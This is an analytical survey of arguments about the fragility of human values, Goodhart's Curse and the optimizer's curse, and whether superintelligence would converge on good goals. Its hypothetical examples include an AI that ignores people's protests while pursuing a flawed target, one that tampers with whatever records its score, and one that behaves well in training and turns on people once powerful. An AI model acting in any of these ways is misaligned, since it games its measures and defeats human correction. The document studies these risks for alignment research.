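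Yudkowsky's main example, which MIRI later adapted for its story about aliens, is a mind that lacks only our dislike of repetition and so replays one excellent experience forever. He adds a mind that wants the feelings of discovery and love but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or whether anyone loves it. A third mind values everything people value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

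People want some novelty for its own sake, and Yudkowsky thinks that most possible agents would not. An obvious objection is that any intelligent agent would have to get bored, because an agent that never tried anything new would learn nothing. Yudkowsky replies that the need to learn gives an agent a reason to explore only as a means to its other goals. A traveller who wants only the best possible dinner should try several restaurants, but once further searching is no longer worthwhile, she should go back to the best one every night.

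The example depends on the judgement that novelty is valuable, which many people share but some don't. A hedonist might think that the best possible future would be endless repetition of the best possible experience. If so, leaving out novelty would be no loss, and the example would show only that the future is fragile by the standards of people who value novelty.

The comparison with a telephone number, in which nine correct digits out of ten are no use, also assumes that a small error in describing human values would lose most of the value. Telephone numbers are fragile because similar numbers usually belong to unrelated people, whereas someone who writes 41 instead of 43 in a street address ends up next door. Yudkowsky says that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it, for example if the missing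 bytes contained the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy the life described. That is plausible for those bytes, but it doesn't show that most sets of 50 bytes are equally important.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson commented when the essay appeared that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with their grand conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks fortunate to us because we judge it by the values it gave us. His reply is consistent, but it makes "worthless" mean worthless by our standards, and Hanson could fairly ask why our standards should govern the distant future.

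Hanson developed the objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He summarises their case as follows: we can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want in new circumstances, and minds that are happy or contain anything of value are rare. He thinks this argument proves far too much, because it would apply equally to any descendants changed by selection or training. By the same reasoning, our biological great-grandchildren would also turn out joyless and dangerous.

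Some people told Hanson that AIs differ from humans because they might change much faster. He replied that human culture changes quickly too, and that he didn't see why clock time should matter more than how much happens to the creatures concerned. Others said that human desires are less flexible than those of AIs, but he thinks culture makes ours quite flexible.

A stronger reply is that our descendants start with human brains and human parents, so they inherit most of the long description of human values without anyone having to write it. In a forum discussion, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion*, one participant makes a similar point about human brains copied into software, which would already have human values, whereas the makers of an AI would have to put the values in. This is a good reason to worry less about the next few generations than about an AI designed from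 scratch. Over very long periods, however, selection could change brains as well as cultures, so Yudkowsky's argument does seem to apply to our distant descendants, and a defender of fragility should probably accept this.

Hanson also doubts that training history is as uninformative as the argument requires. In a comment on a repost of his essay, Falk Lieder argues that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolved minds recognise useful things by a few rough signs, which new products can imitate. Erich Grunewald replies that such reasoning could hardly have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism, though he accepts that it may still give us reason to expect such surprises.

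### Errors that ruin everything and errors that hardly matter

The complexity of our values does not predict how much damage a mistake in describing them will do. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a correct description of what we want. This is essentially a one-bit change, but it leads a strong optimiser to the worst outcome it can reach, and would do so even if the description were only a line long.

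According to the same proposal, small changes usually have small effects if value varies smoothly. Suppose that a good world depends on 1,000 settings, each with its own ideal level, and that a perfect world scores 100. Each setting lowers the score by the square of its distance from the ideal. If a description gets all 1,000 ideal levels wrong by 0.01, a perfect optimiser following it will produce a world that scores 99.9. Doubling all the errors lowers the score only to 99.6. The description is long, but it isn't fragile to errors of this kind, and stronger optimisation only brings the world closer to settings that are slightly wrong.

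How fragile our values are therefore depends on which mistakes are likely. Yudkowsky's examples each leave out a whole value, such as novelty or consciousness, and a longer list of values has more items to forget. Complexity can therefore make fragility more worrying without implying it. The proposal is a middle position: of the approximate descriptions of our values that might realistically end up in an AI, a non-trivial share would lead to catastrophe and a non-trivial share would lead to a good outcome.

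### Products and sums

How the values combine also matters. Suppose the worth of a future depends on health, knowledge, friendship, freedom and novelty, each scored from 0 to 1. We could average the five scores or multiply them.

| Future | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all five | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 1 on four, 0.1 on novelty | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 1 on four, 0 on novelty | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 on all five | 0.50 | 0.03 |

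A future that has no novelty but is otherwise very good is still better than a middling one if its value is the average of its scores for novelty and the other things people care about. If its value is the product of those scores, the zero for novelty makes the whole future worth nothing, however high the other scores are.

An optimiser with an incomplete goal makes this worse. Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide among the five, and each unit raises a score by the same amount. If its goal is the product of the four scores other than novelty, it will give 25 units to each of those four and none to novelty, because effort put into novelty would not advance its goal. The result is still worth 100 if true value is the sum of the units, so the omission does no harm. But if true value is their product, the result is worth zero, whereas an even split would have been worth 20^5, or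 3.2 million.

Real values probably combine products and sums. Consciousness looks like a factor in a product, since most of the other goods seem to lose their value without it, while a good reputation looks more like an item in a sum. This would fit Yudkowsky's claim that some omissions are fatal and others are not.

### No Easy Eutopia

In *No Easy Eutopia*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend a related claim about human societies, that the best futures are a narrow target which even a free and prosperous civilisation could miss. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, with extinction counted as zero. They define value by gambles, so a future falls below half if a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction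 would be better than that future for certain.

They begin with a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. They then look for flaws that its inhabitants might never notice. The population might be far too small, if more flourishing lives make the world better. People might mistreat digital minds, or give them so much power that something distinctively human disappears. A mistaken theory of wellbeing might also lead people to fill the universe with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge were what mattered, or to pursue friendship and knowledge when bliss was what mattered. Often no choice is safe, because an arrangement that looks excellent on one moral view looks disastrous on another.

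Moorhouse and MacAskill model a future's value as a product of factors to explain how one flaw could remove so much of its value. In their toy model, the factor scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their published figures match a product of five factors, with the best feasible future (defined as the 99.9th percentile) worth about 0.48 and the average future about 0.03. By the same calculation, only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half the value of the best. If value were the average of the five scores, about 69 per cent would. The result also depends on the factors being independent. If a society that did well on one factor always did equally well on the rest, the share under the product would rise to about 13 per cent. The model shows how a target can be narrow, but nobody has tested the assumptions on which the result heavily depends.

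In their other argument, which doesn't depend on multiplication, they consider which moral views are "easygoing", meaning that a wide range of futures would count as mostly great, and which are "fussy".

- If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a mostly great future has to use most of the resources within reach, and use them in nearly the best way. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion.
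- If there is an upper limit on the value of the whole universe, human beings can probably affect only a tiny part of the total. Over so small a range value is again roughly proportional to resources, so the same conclusion follows.
- If the limit applies to the difference that humanity makes, and good and bad things are totalled separately, success becomes easy to ruin. In a civilisation spread across all the reachable stars, a single star system's worth of bad things could be enough to keep the future from being mostly great.
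- If the limit applies to that difference but good things can first cancel out bad ones, the view is easygoing. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible, partly because a tiny change in the balance could then move a vast civilisation from being no better than extinction to being nearly ideal.

They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. Their survey covers only views that can rank every pair of prospects and obey the standard axioms of expected utility, so the argument may not apply to someone who thinks that some futures can't be compared. On the views where value grows with resources, much of the fussiness is about scale. The common-sense utopia falls short on those views mainly because it is small, and a person could accept that without thinking that a slightly wrong description of human values would ruin it.

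"Narrow" also means something milder here than it does in *Value is Fragile*. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren or hollow, and might even resemble our own world without its suffering. Yudkowsky's future of endless repetition, by contrast, is meant to be one whose loss nobody would mourn. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that anyone who reached the target would almost certainly have had to aim for it, but they don't infer that people will miss it, since a society might come to agree on the right values, or groups with different values might trade and compromise.

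## The case that strong optimisation finds the errors in its target (Goodhart's Curse)

Goodhart's Curse is meant to explain, without assuming malice, why a powerful search guided by a description of human values would end up at outcomes where that description is wrong. The simplest part of the argument comes from the study of auctions.

### The winner's curse

Oil companies that won auctions for drilling rights often found less oil than they had expected. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, explained why in 1971, and Thaler (1988) credits them with the first discussion of the winner's curse. A company's geologists may be right on average across all the sites they assess, but the auctions it wins are not a random sample of its bids (book extract in Fortune, 2025). The company wins when it bids the most, which tends to happen at sites where its geologists were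 too optimistic.

Thaler recommends auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students. The average bid will very probably be less than the coins are worth, because people are cautious, but the winning bid will be more. Bidders can protect themselves by bidding well below their own estimates. Economic theorists could prove that rational bidders would never make this mistake, but oil companies made it.

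### The optimizer's curse

A single person comparing many options has the same problem, even without rivals. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that she should expect to be disappointed by the option she picks even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its possible errors average to zero. Picking the option with the highest estimate introduces the bias, because an option is more likely to rank first if its error is in its favour.

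Suppose every hotel on a traveller's list would be worth exactly 10 to her, and her estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Her estimate for a single hotel will average 10. The highest of 10 estimates will average about 13.1, the highest of 100 about 15.0, and the highest of 1,000 about 16.5, but the hotel she chooses will still be worth 10. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the same explanation for why second dates are less exciting than first ones.

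The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's correction to their paper (2007) gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values. In the table, the gaps between these values and the disappointment are both measured in standard deviations of the errors.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
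|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had made the problem look much milder, with a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1.

When all the estimates are equally reliable, however, the optimizer's curse is a reason to distrust the forecast but not the decision. The traveller who expected 16.5 and got 10 couldn't have done any better, because all the hotels were worth 10. If the hotels had differed and her estimates had been equally noisy, the one with the highest estimate would still have been her best choice given what she knew. An AI that only ranked its options, without scoring them, would make no forecast that could turn out too high, but it would make the same choices as an AI that did score them.

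### Options with unequal noise

The decision itself can go badly wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. Yudkowsky gives the example of ten options, of which five are worth 10 and have estimates with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 and have estimates with a standard deviation of 100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will usually pick a bad option:

1. The best-looking of the five good options has an average estimate of about 12.3.
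2. A bad option beats that if its error is above 32.3, which is only about a third of a standard deviation. The chance of this is about 37 per cent.
3. The chance that all five bad options fall short is 0.63 multiplied by itself five times, or about 10 per cent.
4. A bad option therefore comes out on top about 90 per cent of the time.

When a bad option wins, its estimate averages about 108, although it is worth −20. Optimising therefore yields about −17 on average, which is worse than the −5 expected from picking an option at random. This never happens in the hotel example.

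Yudkowsky lists several conditions under which someone can safely search a large set of options. The estimates might be very precise, or the best options might be ahead by more than the uncertainty. Most of the error might be common to all the options and so not affect their ranking. Or the searcher might know how good such options usually are and how noisy each estimate is. He adds that gradient ascent, in which a program repeatedly makes whatever small change most improves its score, also selects among a huge number of possibilities without listing them, and it will follow an error upwards as readily as a real improvement.

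### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler proposed a correction based on knowing what such options are usually worth and how noisy the estimates are. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presents it as a straightforward solution. Before choosing, the decision-maker combines each estimate with a prior, which is what she believed about such options beforehand. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the revised estimate is

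prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *σ*²).

Here *s* is the standard deviation of true values in the prior, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the error. A noisy estimate has a small *w*, so the formula moves it most of the way to the prior mean.

In Yudkowsky's example, the true values average −5 and have a standard deviation of 15. If the decision-maker knows this, *w* is 0.98 for the good options and 0.022 for the bad ones. The estimate for the best good option falls from 12.3 to about 12.0, and an estimate of 108 for a bad option falls to about −2.5. The remedy works almost perfectly here, because a bad option would need an error of nearly eight standard deviations to win.

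A reader of Muehlhauser's post asked whether the revised figures have the same problem, since they are estimates too. They don't, provided that the prior and the noise figures are right. An unbiased estimate is right on average over the errors that could have occurred, given the true value, whereas a revised estimate is right on average over the true values that could lie behind the estimate she has. Since she chooses on the basis of the estimates she has, her choice doesn't introduce bias.

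Another reader wasn't sure where the prior should come from. One answer is a hierarchical model, which uses the whole set of estimates to infer how much the options typically differ. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later used this approach. The choice of prior still matters in practice. Mudd and colleagues (2025) studied companies that use the same online experiments both to select changes and to measure their effects, which inflates the measured effects. The researchers propose a Bayesian correction designed to be less sensitive to the choice of prior.

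Yudkowsky's objection is that the remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect knowledge of the noise, and that a wide enough search will find any flaw in either. Suppose, in his own example, that the decision-maker puts the noise in the bad options at 50 when it is really 100. With ten options, a bad one wins about 7 per cent of the time, still much less than the original 90 per cent. But with the same mistake and 1,000 options, 500 of each type, a bad one wins about 86 per cent of the time. An approximate correction that works well for a small search can therefore fail for a large one. A correction that used the right noise figure would work equally well for both.

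### From Goodhart's law to Goodhart's Curse

The optimizer's curse concerns random errors about options that don't themselves change. Goodhart's law, which came from monetary policy, describes another way for a measure to fail. In 1970 economists at the Bank of England, including Goodhart, found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue for relying on interest rates instead of direct limits on lending. Banks then began to compete for deposits by paying much better rates. The main measure of money grew far faster than the relationship implied, and within about two years the relationship had broken down.

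Goodhart's 1975 remark was partly a joke. As *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) words it, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." In this case, the error in the measure arose only after the Bank of England started to rely on the measure and the banks changed their behaviour, so it is not random noise.

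In Goodhart's Curse, Yudkowsky extends the optimizer's curse to a much wider class of errors. The proxy *U* may differ from the true values *V* because of noise, because someone defined the target badly, or because the link between the two fails in unusual conditions. A high *U* can come from a high *V* or from a large *U* − *V*, and an agent that searches only for a high *U* doesn't distinguish between them. Yudkowsky compares the agent to a genie that exploits every loophole in a wish, although the agent has no ill will and no interest in what the wisher meant.

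The problem is harder to correct when the error comes from a bad definition of the goal rather than from random noise. A decision-maker can study her past estimates to find out how noisy they are. The designers of an AI may have no comparable record of how often they leave something out of its goal or how much the omissions matter.

### True values, the formal target and the current estimate

An obvious solution is to have the AI treat its goal as an estimate that it should improve. Yudkowsky's answer distinguishes three quantities:

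- *V* is what people truly value.
- *T* is the formal target, meaning whatever the designers' definition of the goal actually picks out. The AI may not yet know what that is.
- *U* is the AI's current estimate of *T*.

*V* is how good a week at each hotel would be for the traveller. Suppose she tells a booking program to find the hotel with the highest average rating from all its guests, past and future. That average is *T*, and the average of the reviews so far is *U*. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, an average of 25 reviews will typically be off by about 0.2, and an average of 2,500 by about 0.02. The program can therefore bring *U* arbitrarily close to *T* by waiting for more reviews. But if guests give an extra half point to any hotel with free wine, and the traveller doesn't drink, more reviews won't remove that half point, because it is part of *T*.

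Learning therefore reduces one part of Goodhart's Curse, because an AI with better information overrates fewer options by its own standard. The gap between *T* and *V* remains, because nothing the AI learns about *T* can show that *T* was the wrong target. Someone still has to write the rule for learning values, however indirect it is, and Yudkowsky expects strong optimisation to find the mistakes in that rule too.

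His main example is an AI whose designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats what people say and do as evidence, including someone shouting that it mustn't kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and learns exactly what the definition implies. The designers got the definition slightly wrong, and by that definition the best thing to do is feed people heroin, because that is what their brains want most. People shout at the AI to stop, but it carries on because it already knows everything about *T* that it could learn from their shouting.

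### Moral uncertainty as a safeguard

Some people hope to prevent this by making the AI uncertain about values and averse to risk. It would consider many possible utility functions and avoid any action that was terrible under any plausible one. In Yudkowsky's terms, they hope the AI will be uncertain about *T* wherever its estimate differs from *V*, and will therefore avoid the options where the designers forgot to tell it something.

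Yudkowsky thinks this only moves the error, because the safeguard uses the AI's uncertainty as a second proxy, this time for danger. A wide search will tend to find dangerous options that the AI is confident about, either because it is overconfident or because it knows *T* and *T* is wrong, as with the heroin. The second problem gets worse as the AI improves, because the uncertainty that protected people came partly from ignorance, which shrinks as the AI learns.

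Designers could try to make the AI's uncertainty about its target permanent by choosing a target that even a superintelligence couldn't pin down. But if no evidence could settle what the target is, the AI might have no reason to treat people's protests as evidence. Designers could also make the AI so cautious that it never underestimated the danger. Yudkowsky expects that such an AI might never act, and that its frustrated programmers would switch off the caution in cases that looked safe. The AI's search would then find the flaws in their idea of a safe case.

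This is a good argument against relying on uncertainty as a guarantee, but a weaker argument that uncertainty won't help. It shows that an imperfect safeguard leaves some errors for a search to find, but not that those errors are large, that any available plan would exploit them, or that the result would be a disaster. Goodhart's Curse also affects the traveller whose booking program favours wine, yet she ends up in a decent hotel. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a search wide enough to reach the worst remaining errors, which is why he prefers limiting the search, through what he calls mild optimisation, to adding another layer of uncertainty.

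### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that people often run together under the name of Goodhart's law.

Regressional failure comes from selecting for noise along with the goal. Suppose that true value and error are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the proxy is their sum. The highest-scoring of a million options will have a proxy value of about 6.9, but a true value of about half that, or 3.4. The option with the highest true value would be worth about 4.9. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this, but the loss is modest, since 3.4 is far above the average of 0.

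Extremal failure occurs when optimisation reaches conditions in which the usual relationship between the proxy and the true value no longer holds. The people who chose the proxy may have fitted too simple a model to ordinary cases, or the world may work differently at the extremes. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier post by Garrabrant, gives an example in which the options are the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. The proxy score of each option is the number itself, and so is its true value, except that 1,000 is worth 0. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of ten random options has only a 1 per cent chance of choosing 1,000, but someone who picks the highest-scoring of all the options will always choose it.

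Causal failure occurs when someone changes the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who inflates her pupils' marks raises the measure without teaching them anything. Adversarial failure requires another agent with goals of its own. British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill, which left more snakes than before.

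Goodhart's Curse doesn't need all four mechanisms. Yudkowsky assumes an optimiser with no ill will and nobody working against it, so the adversarial mechanism is unnecessary. That mechanism is probably the closest to what happened to Goodhart's measure of money, and *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse* uses it to explain how an AI might behave well in training and turn against people once it had enough power. The Curse can also occur without the causal mechanism, though this gives an AI that acts on the world another way to go wrong, for example by tampering with whatever records its score.

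Regressional failure is enough to make *U* overstate *V*, but it doesn't establish danger, because with equal noise the highest-scoring option is still a very good one. The argument for disaster requires either extremal failure or noise that varies greatly between options and that the optimiser doesn't correct for. This is a much more specific requirement than some error in the target, which nobody disputes.

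### The smile maximiser and the missing conditions

Yudkowsky admits that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse. He says it does little harm if, for example, *U* and *V* are jointly normal and positively correlated. The option with the highest *U* will then have a lower *V* than its score suggests, but probably still a very high one, and choosing it is the best available policy.

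His contrasting case is an AI trained to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness. It would get the most smiles by filling space with tiny molecular smiley faces, which contain no happiness. But an AI that maximised true happiness among human beings would also produce more smiles than there would otherwise have been, even if only about one in 10^30 of the possible number.

Yudkowsky takes this as a hint about the missing condition and offers what he calls a handwave. We can picture each measure as a landscape whose height is the score. The landscape for smiles has many peaks, one of which is also the peak for happiness. People noticed that peak, which is why smiles seemed a reasonable proxy, but it is much lower than the highest one. An AI that could only tell jokes and cure diseases would climb the peak that people had in mind. Reaching the highest one would take an AI that could rearrange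 molecules.

A comment on *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* suggests another condition. It compares the problem to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. What people value usually depends on high-level features of a situation, such as whether anyone in it is happy, and a network has to estimate these from many low-level details. An optimiser that controls those details has many ways to raise the estimate without making anyone happier. It has no such freedom when the problem involves only two correlated numbers, which would explain why the normal distribution causes so little trouble.

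The commenter also speculates that an AI optimising a friend's values instead of one's own would probably do much less damage than one optimising a badly learned proxy, because two friends recognise the same things as happiness or friendship and only weigh them differently. If so, the danger depends more on how *U* differs from *V* than on whether it differs, and strong optimisation might do little damage if the target got the concepts right and the weights only slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's argument for the Curse rested on examples of this sort. Researchers have since proved theorems for some of these cases and run experiments on trained systems.

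## The view that enough intelligence leads to better goals

A small error in an AI's goal would matter much less if the AI noticed and corrected it. Some philosophers and computer scientists expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to do this, because they think working out what is worth wanting is part of being intelligent. On their view, people may well give an AI a bad goal, but an AI far more intelligent than us would stop pursuing it.

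### The argument from moral facts

The boldest version of this view relies on moral realism, which holds that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. The argument has four steps, and the last often goes unstated.

1. There are moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them.
3. Any mind that grasps a moral fact is motivated to act on it.
4. In a superintelligence, this motivation would outweigh whatever goals it had before.

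*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a 2023 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, defends the first three steps. He gives moral realism a probability of 85 per cent. For the second step, he argues that an AI able to take over the world would surely know calculus and that no bachelor can be married. If it can discover truths like these, which aren't learned by observation, he thinks it should be able to discover moral truths too. For the third, he uses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't mind the prospect of agony if it will happen on a Tuesday. He thinks a fully rational person would see that the day makes no difference and start to care, and he expects an AI to lose interest in paperclips in the same way. He is about 50 per cent confident in orthogonality, which implies that he gives the remaining steps a 59 per cent chance if realism is true.

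The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because an AI whose rockets miss can learn that its calculus is wrong, but it may have no such failures to alert it to moral errors. One reader of the essay objected that reasoning mostly makes a mind's beliefs more coherent, and that there may be many coherent moral outlooks, most of them false. A mind that started with false moral beliefs could then reason perfectly and never reach the truth. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning also lets people grasp truths that their earlier beliefs did not suggest.

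Parfit's example is also about a man's own pain. An AI could come to care equally about all its own future days and still ignore everyone else's. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary, but he admits it isn't obvious that rationality requires anyone to care about other people.

A shorter essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, argues from tendencies rather than certainties. It holds that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so they tend to have true moral beliefs, and these constrain their goals. It disputes the strong form of orthogonality and Armstrong's claim that intelligence constrains goals extremely little. It does not dispute the weak form, since a clever paperclip maximiser could still exist among the possible designs. The essay concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral, but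 one commenter noted that a chain of tendencies may not support "likely". If intelligence had a correlation of 0.5 with true moral belief, and true moral belief had a correlation of 0.5 with good goals, the resulting correlation between intelligence and good goals through belief would be only 0.25. Intelligence would then account for about 6 per cent of the variation in goals.

### Aaronson's large angle

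The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, relies more on history than on metaethics. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant and well-read people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks separating intelligence from good goals so completely usually takes some effort. He therefore rejects what he calls the practically relevant version of orthogonality and jokes that he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

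His main reason is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, for example by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. He argues that someone who accepts the practical version of orthogonality can't regard knowledge as a means of moral improvement. He also describes the Second World War as a huge test of the thesis, in which the more moral side won partly because it attracted the more thoughtful people.

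The war is a poor test because the Nazis persecuted Jewish scientists regardless of their ethical views, so many who fled would have had to leave anyway. The point about education is better, but education works on people who already have some sympathy for others. It may show only that knowledge extends concern to more people, not that it can create concern where there was none.

Aaronson expects the objection that human comparisons don't apply to machines. He replies that future AIs may have several goals, or changeable ones. If one of them is the pursuit of wisdom, he is enough of a moral realist to think that pursuit would rule out harvesting people for iron. This is plausible, but the wisdom would then come from a goal the AI already had, so its makers would still have to give it that goal.

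### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Strong moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something must have some motivation, or at least a reason, to do it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung reports a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

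Many internalists also hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither. Others say that stronger desires can defeat moral motivation. If so, the fourth step of the realist argument fails even if the third is true.

Dung argues that even strong internalism gives little reassurance about AI safety. He considers the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well but feels no motivation to act on it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but deny that their statements about right and wrong are genuine moral judgements, because genuine moral judgements involve motivation. A machine could therefore say that killing is wrong, without making a genuine moral judgement, and then turn everyone into paperclips.

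Dung's argument about internalism is convincing if internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A realist might instead make the psychological claim that understanding why suffering is bad changes what any thinker wants. That would be a serious problem for orthogonality, but it would need its own evidence, because the definition of moral judgement can't establish it.

### What a moral superintelligence might do

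Even if all four steps are right, the true morality might not be good for people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) treats the claim that it would be good for them as a separate premise, which anyone relying on the morality of machines has to defend. A powerful utilitarian AI might replace humans with beings that produce more pleasure from the same space and energy. A Kantian AI would treat people as ends and never merely as tools, so it would not lie to them or kill them, but it might do nothing to help them flourish.

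*Against Coercion* (2026) says moral realism has only a "decent chance" of leading humans and machines to the same values, because the moral facts may be hard for either to find. It adds that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow those facts regardless of what its designers wanted. Some people would welcome that, such as Bentham's Bulldog, who says we shouldn't try to stop an AI from killing us if that really were best. But people worried about human extinction may not think that being right about ethics makes an AI any safer.

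### The charge of equivocation

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reduce the argument that AI is dangerous to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which makes the argument invalid.

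In the prediction of superintelligence, they say, the word means general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. This includes stepping back from a goal and asking whether it is a good one. In the orthogonality thesis it has Bostrom's narrow meaning, which they call instrumental intelligence. They try each meaning in both premises and find that neither works:

- If intelligence is general in both, orthogonality becomes doubtful. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised versions, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence would not.
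- If intelligence is instrumental in both, the danger becomes doubtful. The program AlphaGo plays Go superbly but knows nothing beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to look outside the game and consider, say, its electricity supply.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. They think an AI able to do what the general does should also be able to question its goals. They also imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. People who warn of danger from AI assume it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the first thought but not the second.

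The line isn't arbitrary, though, because the first thought is about a means to winning, while the second ranks winning against something else. The general in the example is on the same side of the line as the soldier. She gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, and she doesn't have to ask whether the war is worth winning. An agent can therefore take a very wide view and still treat everything it sees as a means to one end.

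Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might save the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so an AI could not discover better goals by reflecting. They complain that nobody warning of danger has openly defended this. The second is that an AI might see that its goals are bad but have no motivation to change them. They think this would need a substantial defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. Dung, however, thinks this is what the thesis meant all along, since it separates intelligence from final goals and allows a superintelligence to be better at moral reasoning than anyone alive.

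### Häggström's reply

In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), the mathematician Olle Häggström examined moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory that combines orthogonality with instrumental convergence, and found the criticisms far from conclusive. In his reply to Müller and Cannon, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because he can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal.

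He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. But like Gandhi with the murder pill, it could judge a new goal only by its present one, so it would nearly always keep the goal it had. In one exception, a more powerful AI orders a paperclip maximiser to care about ecosystems instead. It threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses, and promises to preserve 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser then rewrites its goal in order to save paperclips.

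Häggström also says that Müller and Cannon confuse being able to consider a thought with being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that people can, but intelligence involves rejecting falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, an AI that cares only about Go will correctly reject the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal.

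His reply answers the charge of equivocation. A machine that can consider every means to its goal is dangerous whether or not it can judge the goal, and Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage. The reply doesn't fully answer their question about reflection, because he defines "negative utility" by the machine's own goal, while a moral realist thinks some outcomes are bad whatever anyone's goals are.

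Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the view that moral facts exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that such an agent will be compelled by its motivation to obey them. If this view is true, a superintelligence may be unable to have a stable desire for paperclips, so he admits that assuming such a desire has "a bit of circularity to it". He doubts that the Tall Order is true but thinks it deserves some probability, which lowers the estimated risk from AI without removing it. For example, if the risk is 10 per cent when the Tall Order is false and zero when it is true, giving it a 20 per cent chance of being true makes the overall risk 8 per cent.

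Petersen writes in *Machines learning values* (2020) that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard, which is a difficulty for anyone who expects machines to improve their own goals. Petersen had earlier defended a more hopeful view in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). People often manage without a single standard because they have many values and can use some to criticise others. For example, a man may give up a feud because he also wants his children to be safe. An AI with a mixture of goals might also use some to criticise others, but what it ended up wanting would depend on the mixture.

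### Intelligence as a choice of values

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) criticises the narrow definition of intelligence. It calls intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as health does. Whoever defines it has to decide which abilities are worth counting. OpenAI's charter, for instance, describes artificial general intelligence in terms of "economically valuable work", which assumes that other kinds of work matter less.

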